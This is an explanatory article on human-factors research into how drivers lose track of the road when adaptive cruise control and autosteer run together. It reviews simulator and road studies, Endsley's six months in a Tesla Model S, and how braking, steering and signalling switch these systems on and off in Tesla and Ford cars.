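# Out-of-the-loop problems in driver assistance, and why adaptive cruise control combined with autosteer creates them

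## What it means for a driver to be out of the loop

Adaptive cruise control holds a speed the driver has set and slows the car to keep a chosen gap behind the vehicle ahead. Lane centering, or autosteer, steers continuously to keep the car in its lane (capitalized, Autosteer is Tesla's product). Many cars can run both together. The driver then doesn't have to steer or control speed from moment to moment, but must still watch the road and take over at once when either system fails. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, use "out of the loop" to describe a driver who has stopped keeping track of the road and the system.

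The loop is a control loop in the engineering sense, in which a controller senses the state of a machine, acts on it, senses the result and acts again. Merat, Seppelt and colleagues (2018), in *The "Out-of-the-Loop" concept in automated driving*, found one of the earliest uses of the phrase "out of the loop" in a 1972 patent for aircraft control, which described a computer directing planes without the human controller. The problem arose late in cars, and much of the thinking about it comes from aviation and process plants.

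### Three tasks, and which of them the car takes over

Merat and colleagues describe driving as three nested control loops. In the innermost loop, the driver steers, brakes and accelerates to hold speed and lane position, making corrections milliseconds or seconds apart. In the middle loop, the driver notices objects and events and carries out manoeuvres, such as changing lanes or getting through an intersection, at intervals of seconds to minutes. In the outermost loop, the driver chooses a destination and route every few minutes or hours.

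Adaptive cruise control takes over speed control in the innermost loop and autosteer takes over steering, so together they leave the driver no task in that loop. Adaptive cruise control also does a small part of the middle loop, since slowing for a slower vehicle is a response to an event. The driver still has to handle the rest of the middle loop, such as noticing a cyclist, debris or a closed lane and deciding what to do about it, and is still responsible for the route.

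The loops depend on each other. How a driver steers within the lane affects which hazards the car meets, and a planned exit affects how the driver positions the car now. The pace of the middle loop also varies with conditions. Drivers rarely have to detect and respond to events on an empty straight road, but they do so almost continuously in stop-and-go traffic or on a winding mountain road. In those conditions, the driver of a car that steers and brakes for itself may have as much to watch as when driving manually.

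SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels, numbered 0 to 5. At Level 1 the car handles either speed or steering, so adaptive cruise control and autosteer are each Level 1 when used alone. Combining them is Level 2, or partial automation, because the car handles both at once. At both levels the driver must still look out for objects and events, respond to them and supervise the system. That changes only at Level 3, where the car does all of the driving under certain conditions and the driver may look away but must take over when the system requests it. At Levels 4 and 5, nobody has to be ready to take over.

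A driver who goes from Level 1 to Level 2 therefore has to watch just as much as before, but no longer has any continuous steering or pedal work to do.

### In, on and out of the loop

Merat and colleagues wrote on behalf of a working group from universities, carmakers and government agencies in Europe, North America and Japan. Its members found that they disagreed about what the loop was. Some researchers used "out of the loop" for anyone who had given up the controls, while others used it only for someone who had stopped paying attention. The group resolved this by considering both whether the driver is physically controlling the car and whether he or she is monitoring the driving situation.

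A driver who both monitors the driving and physically controls the car is in the loop. A driver who monitors without physically controlling the car is on the loop, which is where a Level 2 driver should be. A driver who does not monitor is out of the loop, even when steering by hand, as when someone reads a message on a phone while driving a car without driver assistance. Hands on the wheel are therefore weak evidence of supervision, which is a problem for any driver monitoring system (sensors and software that estimate whether the driver is attentive) that relies on them.

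Monitoring, in this definition, involves more than looking, because Merat and colleagues tie it to situation awareness. This concept, from the engineer Mica Endsley, has three levels: perceiving what is around, understanding what it means, and projecting what will happen next. For example, a driver may see brake lights two cars ahead, understand that the traffic is slowing, and foresee that the gap in front will close within seconds. The "driving situation" also includes the automated system, so a driver who sees a bend but does not know whether autosteer is still on is missing part of it. Monitoring need not take much effort, and a practised driver on a familiar road can stay in the loop largely by habit.

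The group treated the three states as ranges on a continuum. For example, a driver is still partly in the steering loop if the car steers but also passes forces back through the wheel. *The Human Factors of Transitions in Highly Automated Driving* (Louw, 2017) provides some experimental support for this graded view, from simulator experiments at a higher level of automation than Level 2. Louw took drivers out of the loop to different degrees for short periods by obscuring their view with light or heavy fog and by giving some of them another task. The further out of the loop they had been, the longer they took to resume control in a critical event. After these short periods, however, the quality of their control did not differ, and differences in where they looked disappeared within three seconds of the fog lifting.

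The group wanted to separate being out of the loop from its consequences, but it also wrote that researchers can assume a driver is out of the loop when the driver responds to an impending collision later or less well than in manual driving. If a late response is the evidence that a driver was out of the loop, being out of the loop cannot also explain the late response. Recording where drivers look gives a second, independent measure, though this doesn't show whether they understood what was there. The group also acknowledged in 2018 that the common claim that automation compromises drivers' ability to intervene was "currently without concrete evidence".

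### Why acting helps people to notice

A driver who is steering has to watch the road. Merat and colleagues, drawing on work by Land and Horwood in 1995, describe how the eyes alternate between a distant region of the road, which shows what is coming, and a near region, which shows where the car is in its lane. Each correction of the wheel changes the view, and the next glance checks the result. The driver also feels the correction through the hands and the seat. Once autosteer holds the lane, the driver can still choose to watch the road but no longer has to do so to keep the car in its lane.

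Early evidence that this coupling matters came from a University of Illinois study, *The Effects of Participatory Mode and Task Workload* (Wickens and Kessel, 1977). Five students on a basic flying course kept a cursor on a target that wandered across a screen. On some trials they moved the cursor with a hand control, and on others they watched an autopilot do it, which the experimenters had tuned to make errors about as large as the student's own. From time to time the cursor's response changed abruptly. Control inputs that had mostly set its speed now made it accelerate, and it became much harder to keep steady. The students had to squeeze a trigger when they noticed the change.

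Participants in Wickens and Kessel's study noticed changes considerably sooner when they steered than when they watched, but they did not notice more of them. Without a side task, they caught roughly half of the changes within six seconds when steering and roughly seven in ten when watching, with slightly more false alarms when watching. Wickens and Kessel combined hits and false alarms into a single score and judged the steerers only slightly less accurate. They attributed the steerers' speed to proprioception, the sense of one's own limbs and their movements. A person at the controls begins adapting to a change within a second or two and can feel that adaptation, whereas a watcher has to wait until the error on the screen grows. The response times fit this account, since steerers' detections accumulated steeply for the first second or so and then slowed, while watchers' detections accumulated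 at a steadier rate.

In that experiment the same five people both steered and watched, so they could use what they had learned by steering when they watched. Kessel and Wickens (1978), in *The Internal Model*, therefore split eighteen students into separate groups. Those who steered were faster and more accurate than those who watched, and the gap was about five times as large as in the earlier experiment. When some of the students then changed roles, those who had steered first became better watchers than people who had only watched. Watching first gave only a small, temporary advantage in steering. If this carries over to cars, today's drivers supervise the combined system with a skill they learned without it, and someone who learned to drive mostly with the system on might supervise it less well.

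Other experiments suggest the opposite. *Is Something Wrong?* (Gawron, 2019), a review of research on failure detection, describes a 1977 study by Ephrath and Curry in which fifteen professional pilots landed a flight simulator with no visibility. The pilots detected a fault more slowly when flying the affected axis by hand than when the autopilot was flying it, and they missed faults only on axes they flew by hand. To reconcile the conflicting results, Rouse suggested in 1981 that controlling a system helps a person detect a fault when it provides cues to the fault and leaves them enough capacity to use those cues, but is otherwise just extra work. Gawron finds this plausible. Steering along a motorway is light work for an experienced driver, and the wheel provides plenty of cues, so ordinary driving is probably closer to the Illinois task than to a blind landing. This is only an analogy,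 though, and a driver would not feel every kind of fault in a car.

### From process plants to situation awareness

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) turned observations like these into a general argument, though it was mainly about process plants. It argues that a designer who regards the operator as unreliable automates everything possible and leaves the operator with whatever the designer could not work out how to automate. Typically that means watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails. But an operator who only watches gets out of practice. A skilled operator brings a process to a new setting with a few smooth actions, while an unpractised one repeatedly overshoots and corrects. The operator therefore has less skill when taking over, even though something has already gone wrong and the job needs more skill than usual.

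Bainbridge also pointed out that operators need time to learn what a process is currently doing. Operators of manually controlled plants would come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for it. An operator who has to take over in a hurry acts on minimal information. Where failures develop within a few seconds, she argued that the response must be automatic and reliable, and that nobody should build the process if such a response is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. She had nuclear reactors in mind and thought aircraft usually allowed more time. A car drifting out of its lane at motorway speed, like a failing reactor, leaves only a few seconds to respond.

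The Illinois studies had timed detection. Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, examined situation awareness, or what people understood, and how fast they could decide. Participants did a navigation task with an expert system, a program that stands in for a specialist's judgement. The conditions varied how much of the deciding the person kept, from navigating unaided to full automation. Then the expert system failed, and people had to decide for themselves. Lower situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure, and how much awareness people lost depended heavily on the level of control they had kept. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing, in which people watched a machine produce an answer instead of working one out themselves. Lost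 feedback from a steering wheel could hardly explain the result, because the task was to choose a route.

It also matters which part of a job the machine takes. In *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997), thirty students cleared coloured boxes from a screen before the boxes reached the centre, under ten different divisions of labour with a computer. They cleared considerably more boxes when they chose the strategy and the computer helped carry it out than when they did everything by hand. When the computer also helped devise the strategy, the number fell. Handing over the execution did not harm these students because the thinking in their task lay in the strategy. In the innermost loop of driving, thinking and execution are harder to separate, because much of what a driver knows about the car's position comes from correcting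 it.

### Four ways in which performance suffers

Endsley's lecture slides *Situation Awareness and the Future of Automation* trace the loss of awareness to lapses in monitoring, passive processing and changes in feedback. Endsley's slides from 2000 list poor mental models separately from the out-of-the-loop problem. These four problems are worth distinguishing because a driver can have one without the others.

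Lapsed monitoring is the most familiar way of being out of the loop. Bainbridge, citing vigilance research from 1950, wrote that even a highly motivated person can keep effective visual attention on a source where very little happens for only about half an hour. Many motorway trips last longer. Trust in the automation makes monitoring worse. In experiments that Gawron summarises, people who controlled an engine-status task themselves detected 70% of engine malfunctions, while people who had automation to do it detected fewer than 40%, and the more reliable the automation was, the fewer of its failures they caught. *From Here to Autonomy* (Endsley, 2017) calls this pattern the automation conundrum, in which the people who oversee a system become less aware and less able to take over as it becomes more reliable. An autosteer system that goes wrong twice a year gives its driver far less reason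 to watch than one that wanders every few minutes.

A driver can slip into passive processing while still watching the road. Someone steering through a bend has to judge how tight it is. With autosteer on, the driver only has to find nothing wrong with what the car is doing, and can do that with a much poorer understanding of the bend. Similarly, Bainbridge noticed that plant operators who had to keep a written log so that they would pay attention could write down numbers without noticing what they were.

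Missing feedback means that some information no longer reaches the driver. When the system steers, the driver doesn't feel the forces and small corrections that Wickens and Kessel's students felt through the hand. An automatic controller can also mask a growing fault by compensating for it. Kaber and Endsley describe a Boeing 747 over the Pacific whose autopilot compensated for a gradually failing engine, so the pilot didn't know about the problem until the autopilot itself failed and the jet fell thousands of feet. Autosteer that holds the lane against a strengthening crosswind would similarly hide the change from the driver until it stopped steering. Bainbridge recommended that automatic systems should fail obviously.

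A driver with a wrong mental model is mistaken about what the system does, when or why. Merat and colleagues include drivers who cannot anticipate which situations the system can't handle, and they list unnoticed mode changes among the possible consequences of automation. A mode is a state of the system that determines which tasks it performs and how it responds to the driver. Mode confusion means believing the system is in one mode when it is in another. Even two systems that can each be on or off allow four combinations. Bainbridge observed that people develop knowledge of a process only by using it and getting feedback on whether they were right, so a driver whose car has coped with everything so far has had little chance to learn its limits. Such a driver may see a stationary vehicle in good time but wait for the car to brake, and an inattention alert would not help because the driver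 is already watching the road.

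## Simulator comparisons of adaptive cruise control alone and with automatic steering

A driver who adds autosteer to adaptive cruise control gives up steering, the last continuous task of driving. The effect of this change is hard to isolate on public roads because drivers choose when to switch each system on. In a simulator, experimenters can keep the road the same and change only which tasks the car performs.

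### The same motorway, driven three times

Carsten, Lai and colleagues (2012), in *Control task substitution in semi-automated driving*, tested adaptive cruise control with and without automatic steering on 49 experienced drivers, nearly all of them men, at the University of Leeds. Their simulator was a Jaguar cab inside a projection dome that moved on rails, so drivers felt some of the forces of braking and cornering. Each person drove the same 55 miles of motorway three times, taking about 45 minutes each time. On the first drive, they controlled both speed and steering themselves. On the second, 25 of them had adaptive cruise control and still steered, while the other 24 had automatic steering and still controlled their speed. On the third, everyone had both systems. The experimenters told drivers that the systems were completely reliable but that they should take as much care as on a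 real road. Drivers could bring things to do, such as magazines, snacks, puzzles and DVDs.

The table gives the average share of each drive during which a DVD was running.

| Group | Manual | One system | Both systems |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adaptive cruise control first | 3.5% | 4.0% | 23.1% |
| Automatic steering first | 1.6% | 18.0% | 43.7% |

Adaptive cruise control alone barely changed the figure. The figure rose almost sixfold when the same drivers also got automatic steering. Drivers who got automatic steering before adaptive cruise control turned to the DVD one drive earlier, and used it more than the other group once they had both systems. Every rise within a group was statistically significant except the half-point rise with adaptive cruise control alone. The differences between the groups were not statistically significant. The experiment is good evidence that drivers took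 up other activities once the car controlled both speed and steering, but weaker evidence that automatic steering alone distracts drivers more than adaptive cruise control alone.

Carsten and colleagues also tracked drivers' eyes. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving on workload*, a review by de Winter, Happee and colleagues (2014), reports that drivers looked at the road 72% of the time in manual driving and 53% of the time with both systems. Adaptive cruise control alone also significantly reduced the time drivers spent looking at the centre of the road. Speed control therefore frees some attention, but these drivers seem to have used it to glance elsewhere rather than to watch films.

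Carsten and colleagues fixed the order of the drives to see how experience with one system carried over to using both. As a result, drivers got both systems only after an hour and a half on the same road, when they may simply have been bored. A measure of eyelid closure showed no consistent increase in tiredness from drive to drive, but this does not rule out boredom.

### Why steering ties the eyes to the road

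On an open motorway, drivers hold their speed mostly through feedback, correcting it when they notice that the car has sped up or slowed down. Steering also needs preview, because drivers read the bend ahead and turn the wheel to suit it. Carsten and colleagues proposed this difference as the explanation for their results after seeing them. Their explanation fits what was already known about how drivers alternate between near and far regions of the road when they steer.

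A driver who steers also has little time to look away. Carsten and colleagues cite a 1996 study by Van Winsum and Godthelp, who measured how long a car would take to cross a lane marking if the driver did nothing. In curves, this margin typically fell to a minimum of between 2.5 and 2.9 seconds. Someone who looks at a screen for longer than that risks leaving the lane. Adaptive cruise control does not extend the margin, but with autosteer the driver doesn't need it as long as the system works.

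Drivers with automatic steering alone still have to watch the gap to the vehicle ahead. In the Leeds experiment, there was rarely a vehicle ahead in the same lane, so these drivers had little to watch for. Heavy traffic would probably have narrowed the difference between the two systems, because keeping a gap would then also have required frequent looks.

Using both systems together therefore has a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. As long as one remaining task needs frequent looks at the road, the driver cannot look away for long, so automating the other task changes little. Workload ratings show the pattern most clearly. *The effects of driving with different levels of unreliable automation* (De Winter, Stanton and colleagues, 2016) cites two simulator studies by Young and Stanton in which drivers rated their workload from 0 to 100%. Manual driving scored 57%, adaptive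 cruise control alone 44% and automatic steering alone 41%. If the reductions of 13 and 16 points had added up, driving with both systems would have scored 28%, but it scored 12%. The Leeds DVD figures are less consistent. By the same arithmetic, both groups should have reached about 20% with both systems, but one reached 23% and the other 44%.

Automatic steering may also change what drivers believe about adaptive cruise control. In *Understanding Lane-Keeping Assist*, Sullivan and Flannagan had 32 people each drive one of two car models on a real divided highway, once a week for five weeks. Both models had adaptive cruise control that worked down to a standstill. One model also steered continuously to stay in the middle of the lane, while the other steered only when it neared a lane marking. Drivers of the continuously steering model rated its *cruise control* as more suitable for curvy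 roads (3.5 out of 5, against 2.5) and for situations with a stopped vehicle in the road. Sullivan and Flannagan suggest that drivers credited the whole car with more ability because they kept feeling the steering corrections. The two models also differed in size and price, so steering may not be the only reason.

### How much attention the second system frees

De Winter and colleagues' 2014 review includes 32 studies in which drivers filled in a standard workload questionnaire after driving. Average workload was 43.5% for manual driving, 38.6% with adaptive cruise control and 22.7% when the car controlled both speed and steering. The review also compares 12 studies in which drivers worked through tasks on a screen in the car at their own pace. They completed 112% as many tasks with adaptive cruise control as in manual driving, and 261% as many with both systems.

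The last percentage, an average from nine experiments, should be interpreted with some care. Six of the experiments were by Young and Stanton, who used the same figure-comparison task each time. In one of the other three, which had ten participants, the number of completed tasks rose more than fivefold. Without that experiment, the average falls to about 228%, still far above the figure for adaptive cruise control alone.

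The review also covers side tasks that drivers could do without looking away from the road, such as remembering words or adding up the lengths of traffic jams announced on the radio. Drivers generally did these tasks about as well in manual driving as with either level of automation, though there were few such experiments. If automatic steering mainly freed drivers' capacity to think, they should have improved on these tasks too, so the large gain on screen tasks suggests that it mainly lets them look away from the road.

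De Winter and colleagues used "highly automated driving" to mean any system that controlled both speed and steering. The category therefore mixes Level 2 systems, which the driver must supervise, with systems that let the driver look away. Drivers who believe they don't have to supervise will report less work, so the drop to 22.7% probably overstates how much workload falls for a Level 2 driver who supervises conscientiously.

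### What drivers do with the freed attention

Drivers can use the attention that automation frees to watch the road. One way to measure situation awareness is to freeze the simulation, blank the screens and ask drivers what was around them. In a study by Ma and Kaber that the review describes, drivers with adaptive cruise control answered 83% of these questions correctly, against 68% for manual drivers, with nine people in each group. Drivers can also notice more when steering is automated as well. Davis and colleagues asked twelve people in a real military convoy to look out for barrels, cones and trash cans. The participants spotted 47% of them when the vehicle followed the convoy automatically and 39% when they drove it themselves.

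Barnard and Lai gave drivers visual tasks, such as reading a map, while objects such as sheep and police cars suddenly appeared at the roadside. In contrast to the previous result, drivers spotted fewer of the objects with both systems on (63%) than in manual driving (77%). The study had only six participants, but its result fits the rest of the review by De Winter and colleagues. They concluded that automation improves situation awareness when drivers want to watch their surroundings or are told to, and worsens it when they turn to other things.

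On an ordinary journey, nobody asks the driver to look for barrels. The Leeds drivers had only a general instruction to take care, and many chose to watch a DVD. The increase in situation awareness is therefore real, but it is better evidence of drivers' ability than of how they are likely to act.

Drivers can also choose when to use a system, but most of these experiments did not let them. In *Effects of Cognitive Distraction and Driving Environment Complexity on Adaptive Cruise Control*, Halin, Van Droogenbroeck and Devue (2025) let 29 people switch adaptive cruise control on and off as they liked during six simulated drives of about eight minutes each, through a small town and along a highway. The drives had three levels of traffic, and the most complex included roadworks. On half of the drives, participants also had to add pairs of two-digit numbers read aloud to them.

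Halin and colleagues found that drivers used adaptive cruise control less of the time in complex traffic. Mental arithmetic did not significantly change how much they used it, though with only 29 participants the study could have missed an effect. Drivers kept their lane better with the system on, as one would expect if they shifted some attention from controlling speed to steering. The traffic result is harder to interpret because the simulator's brake pedal did nothing while adaptive cruise control was on, and drivers had to press a button to switch the system off first. In real cars the brake normally overrides cruise control, so participants may have been warier of using this version in traffic.

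### What happens when the automation fails

Evidence is mixed on whether drivers with both systems recover less well from a failure, as would be expected if they look away more. In a simulator study by Strand and colleagues, described in the 2014 review, the car ahead braked hard and the automation failed without warning. Of the drivers with both systems, 43% passed the point at which a collision became unavoidable, against 22% of those with adaptive cruise control alone. Young, however, found almost no difference in a similar test, in which 27 of 44 drivers responded to a failure of adaptive cruise control and 25 of 44 to a failure of both systems. Experience mattered far more, as only 16 of the 44 drivers responded to the first failure they met, but 36 responded to the second.

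Warning time also matters. In one experiment in the review, both systems failed two seconds before a curve, with an audible alert at the moment of failure, and none of the five drivers stayed on the road. In another, inattentive drivers avoided a stationary object when alerted five or seven seconds ahead. The car can give such an alert only if it detects that it is about to fail, so it cannot warn of an obstacle that its sensors have missed.

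De Winter and colleagues' 2016 study, from TU Delft and the University of Southampton, tested drivers who were mostly Southampton students. They had reason to expect trouble, because the experimenters told them that the automation was imperfect and because they had to intervene about once every three minutes. They also had to press a button whenever a diamond on the main screen turned into a triangle, which kept their eyes on the road ahead.

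In the first experiment, 24 people drove through a town on a desktop simulator. In the session with speed and steering automated throughout, the car normally slowed almost to a standstill at red lights. At two junctions, it slowed only to 11 km/h, and the automation then switched off without warning 12 to 20 metres before the junction. Drivers had roughly four to six seconds to brake at that speed. Eight of the 24 ran a red light, compared with four in manual driving, even though manual drivers had to handle every red light on the route themselves. Nobody in the automated session hit a pedestrian who walked out in front of the car. The failure at the red lights was harder to notice than a pedestrian in the road, because the car slowed as if it were working properly and the only sign of the failure was a change in its sound.

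The second experiment tested 27 other people in a more realistic simulator and compared adaptive cruise control alone, automatic steering alone, both and neither. At one point in each session, the car ahead braked hard and the automation switched off. All five collisions happened with adaptive cruise control alone, the opposite of what Strand and colleagues found. Adaptive cruise control kept a gap of just over 20 metres with or without automatic steering, about half of what drivers chose for themselves, so the shorter gap cannot explain why drivers with both systems avoided collisions. Perhaps they could give all their attention to the car ahead because they expected a failure every few minutes and did not have to steer.

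In both experiments, drivers found using both systems less physically demanding than driving manually, but most also found it more frustrating, probably partly because they could not override the automation at will. Seventeen of the 27 people in the second experiment wrote that using both systems had made them complacent or distracted, even though they had reacted quickly.

### The general trade-off and the dispute about it

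Many human-factors researchers expect this kind of trade-off wherever people supervise machines. They expect more automation to improve performance while the machine works, but to leave people performing worse when it fails. They call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree has farther to fall. Pooled results from eighteen experiments, in fields such as aviation and process control, broadly support it. As the degree of automation rose, routine performance improved, with a rank correlation of 0.51 (1 would mean that more automation always went with better performance). Performance after a breakdown got worse, with a correlation of −0.34. This decline seemed greatest where the machine went from analysing information to choosing what to do, though at most six of the experiments tested that change.

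It isn't clear how this applies to adding autosteer. Adaptive cruise control already selects and carries out actions, so a driver who uses it is already past that threshold. Automatic steering does the same for a second task. A scale of how fully one task is automated cannot rank speed control against steering, and Carsten and colleagues made much the same complaint. Drivers treated the two systems differently even though both count as the same level of automation.

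Jamieson and Skraaning raise a broader objection in a response to Kaber, who had worried that individual experiments on levels of automation gave inconsistent results. They doubt that such data can be used to predict how people will perform with a reasonably complex system. In their view, complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, and their behaviour emerges from the interaction of many parts. They would rather study work in complex settings and draw design principles from what they find. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, defends the trade-off model and argues that simplifying it in some respects and elaborating it in others can meet some of Kaber's concerns.

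The driving experiments give the trade-off model mixed support. Drivers looked away more when using both systems, as the model would predict, and the near-collisions in Strand and colleagues' study also fit it. But the five collisions in the Southampton simulator are evidence against it, and so much depended on warnings, expectations and the kind of failure that the degree of automation alone would have been a poor predictor of who crashed. For cars, the trade-off is better treated as a reason to test how drivers recover from failure than as a prediction of how well they will recover.

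### From the simulator to the road

Almost all the workload studies in the 2014 review took place in simulators, and about two-thirds of the experiments used simulators that did not move. Drivers in a fixed simulator lack the motion cues they would have on the road. In one road study, drivers valued the deceleration they felt when adaptive cruise control began to slow the car, because it drew their attention to a developing conflict. Without this cue, drivers may notice a problem later. Drivers also cannot get hurt in a simulator, so watching a film there is less risky than on the road.

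One research team compared adaptive cruise control alone with adaptive cruise control plus automatic steering, both in a simulator and in real cars on a test track. In the simulator, drivers turned their heads well away from the road two to three times as often with both systems on. On the track, the share of time they spent looking away rose by only a third. Even so, six of the twelve track drivers texted or emailed with both systems on, and ten reached into the back of the car, while only one or two did such things with adaptive cruise control alone. Drives with both systems lasted about twice as long, which may explain part of that gap.

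Simulators may also make the problem look smaller than it is. The experiments in the review's workload comparisons lasted an hour on average and three hours at most, too short for drivers to get used to a system as they would over months. Drivers can get bored quickly, though. When Omae and colleagues took 30 people around a test track in a real automated car, eight fell asleep, even though the researchers had told them that the steering might fail and they would have to intervene.

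Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload*, pooled 41 studies that compared Level 2 with manual driving, 19 of them on real roads. Drivers were more likely to look away from the road and do other things when the car handled speed and steering, in line with the Leeds result. The studies measured mental workload with physiological measures, reaction tests and questionnaires, and the pooled results showed no overall difference. The large drop in effort that de Winter and colleagues reported in 2014 therefore seems not to carry over to systems that drivers must supervise. Watching for a failure takes effort, so a driver who does it properly may end up no more rested than one who steers.

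## Six months in a Tesla Model S: how speed control and autosteer interact

Mica Endsley, who developed the three-level account of situation awareness, drove a Tesla Model S for six months, far longer than any of the simulator experiments lasted. She published the results in *Autonomous Driving Systems* (2017). As the study's only participant, she recorded her experiences in real driving, assessed her own situation awareness and noted the problems she had with the automation. The car had Autopilot, which combines adaptive cruise control (which Tesla calls Traffic-Aware Cruise Control) with Autosteer.

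Heikoop, de Winter and colleagues write in *Acclimatizing to automation* that Endsley reported better situation awareness with the automation on, because controlling the car took less of her attention and left more for traffic and road signs. On a scale from 0 to 5, her workload averaged about 1.3 in the first two months and 1.0 in the next two. Her trust in the system and satisfaction with it also grew over the six months.

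But Endsley also lost attention at times and was more easily distracted. She concluded that the automation had made her awareness more variable. The simulator studies also found both gains and losses in awareness, but here the same person experienced both. Average awareness is therefore a poor guide to safety, since a driver who is alert for fifty minutes and inattentive for ten may meet a stopped truck during those ten. Endsley also assessed her own awareness, and because people can't report hazards they never noticed, she may have overrated it when it was lowest.

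Endsley also found the system hard to learn. She described problems with driver training, forming a mental model, mode confusion and modes that affected each other unexpectedly. In *Is partially automated driving, a bad idea?*, Banks, Eriksson and colleagues gave participants only a brief introduction to a Model S, because people who bought a new car got no extra training in its automation either. Tesla also kept changing the software in cars it had already sold. Banks and colleagues think these updates partly explain why Endsley still had trouble after months of practice, even though she was a leading expert on such problems.

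### Separate decisions instead of continuous control

Endsley described the driver's new job as "serial discrete control". Someone steering by hand constantly makes small corrections, but a driver using the combined system makes one choice at a time, such as a speed, a following distance or a lane change, and the car controls the steering and speed in between. *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) similarly describes people who supervise automation as monitoring and adjusting it intermittently.

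When overtaking, a driver steering by hand checks the next lane and moves over, and can slow down or turn back at any point using the same wheel and pedals. With Autosteer, the driver switches on the turn signal, and the car changes lanes if the markings permit it and the cameras have a clear view and detect nothing in the way, according to the *Autosteer* chapter of Tesla's Model 3 owner's manual. Midway through, the car must also detect the far marking of the new lane, or it returns to the old one. The driver has to decide whether to request the lane change, check that the car has started it, and watch whether it finishes. If the car turns back, the driver may have only a moment to decide whether to take the wheel.

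The turn signal can also affect speed. With adaptive cruise control on and a slower vehicle ahead, signalling briefly at more than 45 mph can make the car accelerate towards that vehicle, to help with overtaking. If Autosteer is on as well, signalling fully makes the car change lanes. In the right-most lane of an American highway, within 50 metres of an exit, signalling right makes the car slow down for the exit. To predict what the signal will do, a driver therefore needs to know which systems are on and where the car is.

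Endsley also found that drivers had to make more complex decisions. At roadworks, for example, a manual driver decides how to get through. A driver with both systems on must also judge whether the car can handle the roadworks and, if not, which system to switch off and how early.

Fewer, larger decisions might be easier to manage. In slides from 2018, Endsley ordered ways of controlling a machine by how detailed the person's instructions are, from manual control to stating a goal. She recommended the goal end of the scale for people who work with autonomous systems, and called for a machine that can handle a wide range of conditions. A combined system that needs supervision is somewhere in the middle of the scale. It takes over the detailed work of steering, but the driver still has to manage speed, following distance and lane changes separately, and step in when the system can't handle the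 conditions.

### Which events stop speed control, steering or both

Either the driver or the car can switch off one system without switching off the other. The table compares the Model 3 with Ford's BlueCruise, a combined system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain roads. The Tesla entries come from the *Autosteer* chapter and from Tesla's *Autopilot Features*, another edition of the manual. Most of the Ford entries come from *Adaptive Cruise Control*, a collection of slides that Ford submitted to the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). "Probably" marks entries inferred from the makers' lists of what does and doesn't switch a system off.

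| Event | Tesla: speed | Tesla: steering | Ford: speed | Ford: steering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Driver presses the brake | Stops | Stops | Probably stops | Stops |
| Driver presses the accelerator | Driver overrides it; set speed returns on release | Continues up to 85 mph | Driver overrides it | Probably continues |
| Driver turns the wheel | Continues or stops, depending on a setting | Stops, with a chime | Probably continues | Goes to standby without a chime, then restarts by itself |
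| Lane lines disappear | Probably continues | May follow the vehicle ahead; if it can't steer, tells the driver to take over | Probably continues | Stops if it detects no lane marking |
| Vehicle ahead leaves the lane | Speeds up to the set speed | Continues, but may lose its guide if the lines are missing too | Speeds up to the set speed | Probably continues |
| Hands-free road ends | Continues (hands-on at all times) | Continues, but stops taking exits by itself | Probably continues | Probably continues, but needs hands on the wheel |

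Braking is the safest way out of either combined system, since it stops the automatic steering in both cars and the speed control in the Tesla and probably in the Ford. Ford's own descriptions differ on the details. In slides from Ford's European arm, Nold (2023) shows BlueCruise as off after the driver brakes and describes braking as cancelling both adaptive cruise control and lane centering. Ford's instructions for using BlueCruise also list the brake as a way to switch it off. According to a Ford troubleshooting page, however, braking puts BlueCruise in standby and adaptive cruise control remains "on". This probably means that cruise control remembers its speed and waits for the driver to resume it, but someone who took "on" literally could expect the car to keep its distance when it no longer does.

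If the driver presses the accelerator while autosteer is on, a Tesla keeps steering itself but the driver controls the speed. The manual warns that while the pedal is pressed, the car will not brake for obstacles it has detected. Neither manual driving nor adaptive cruise control alone can produce this combination, because here the wheel still moves by itself, which gives the driver a reason to think the car is handling everything.

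Turning the wheel has the least predictable result. The result depends on which of two settings the Tesla owner has chosen for starting the systems. With "Single Click", one press of a button on the wheel starts both cruise control and Autosteer, and steering by hand stops both. With "Double Click", one press starts cruise control, two presses start Autosteer as well, and steering by hand stops only Autosteer.

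Suppose a driver using Double Click steers off a motorway onto an exit ramp. Autosteer chimes and stops, but cruise control is still on, possibly at motorway speed. The car may slow down for the ramp, though the manual warns drivers not to count on this. A driver who thinks that steering also turned off cruise control could be slow to brake. Single Click avoids that mistake, but it can surprise a driver who steers around debris in fast traffic, because cruise control also turns off and the car immediately slows as if the driver had lifted a foot off the accelerator.

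Ford's BlueCruise gives the driver less notice of steering changes. It goes into standby when the driver steers and makes no sound because, according to the slides, the driver caused the change. It resumes steering by itself once conditions allow. This is convenient after a deliberate swerve, but a driver who nudges the wheel by accident has no reason to check the display for a change.

Both systems can also depend on the vehicle ahead. When a Tesla can't detect lane markings, it may work out its lane from the vehicle it is following. If that vehicle then changes lanes, Autosteer can no longer use it to find the lane, just as cruise control becomes able to speed up. The combination can therefore fail in a way that a driver who understood each system separately might not expect.

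Autosteer also changes how the speed control works while both are on. If the car can't detect the speed limit, Autosteer limits cruising speed to 45 mph, and the driver can raise it again after steering by hand. On a residential road or one without a centre divider, it allows at most 5 mph over the speed limit. A driver who repeatedly ignores reminders to pay attention loses Autosteer for the rest of the trip, and five such shutdowns can suspend it for a week, but cruise control remains available during the suspension.

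### How many modes there are to keep track of

De Winter and colleagues, drawing on work by Sarter and Woods, explain that people are more likely to mistake a system's mode when it has many modes and when the surroundings can trigger a mode change automatically. Autosteer adds more modes and more ways for the surroundings to trigger a change.

A Tesla with cruise control alone has four basic states: off, controlling speed, overridden by the accelerator, and holding at a standstill. Autosteer can run in every state except off, which brings the total to seven. On highways, an optional feature called Navigate on Autosteer also changes lanes and takes exits to follow a route, which adds three more states, for a total of ten.

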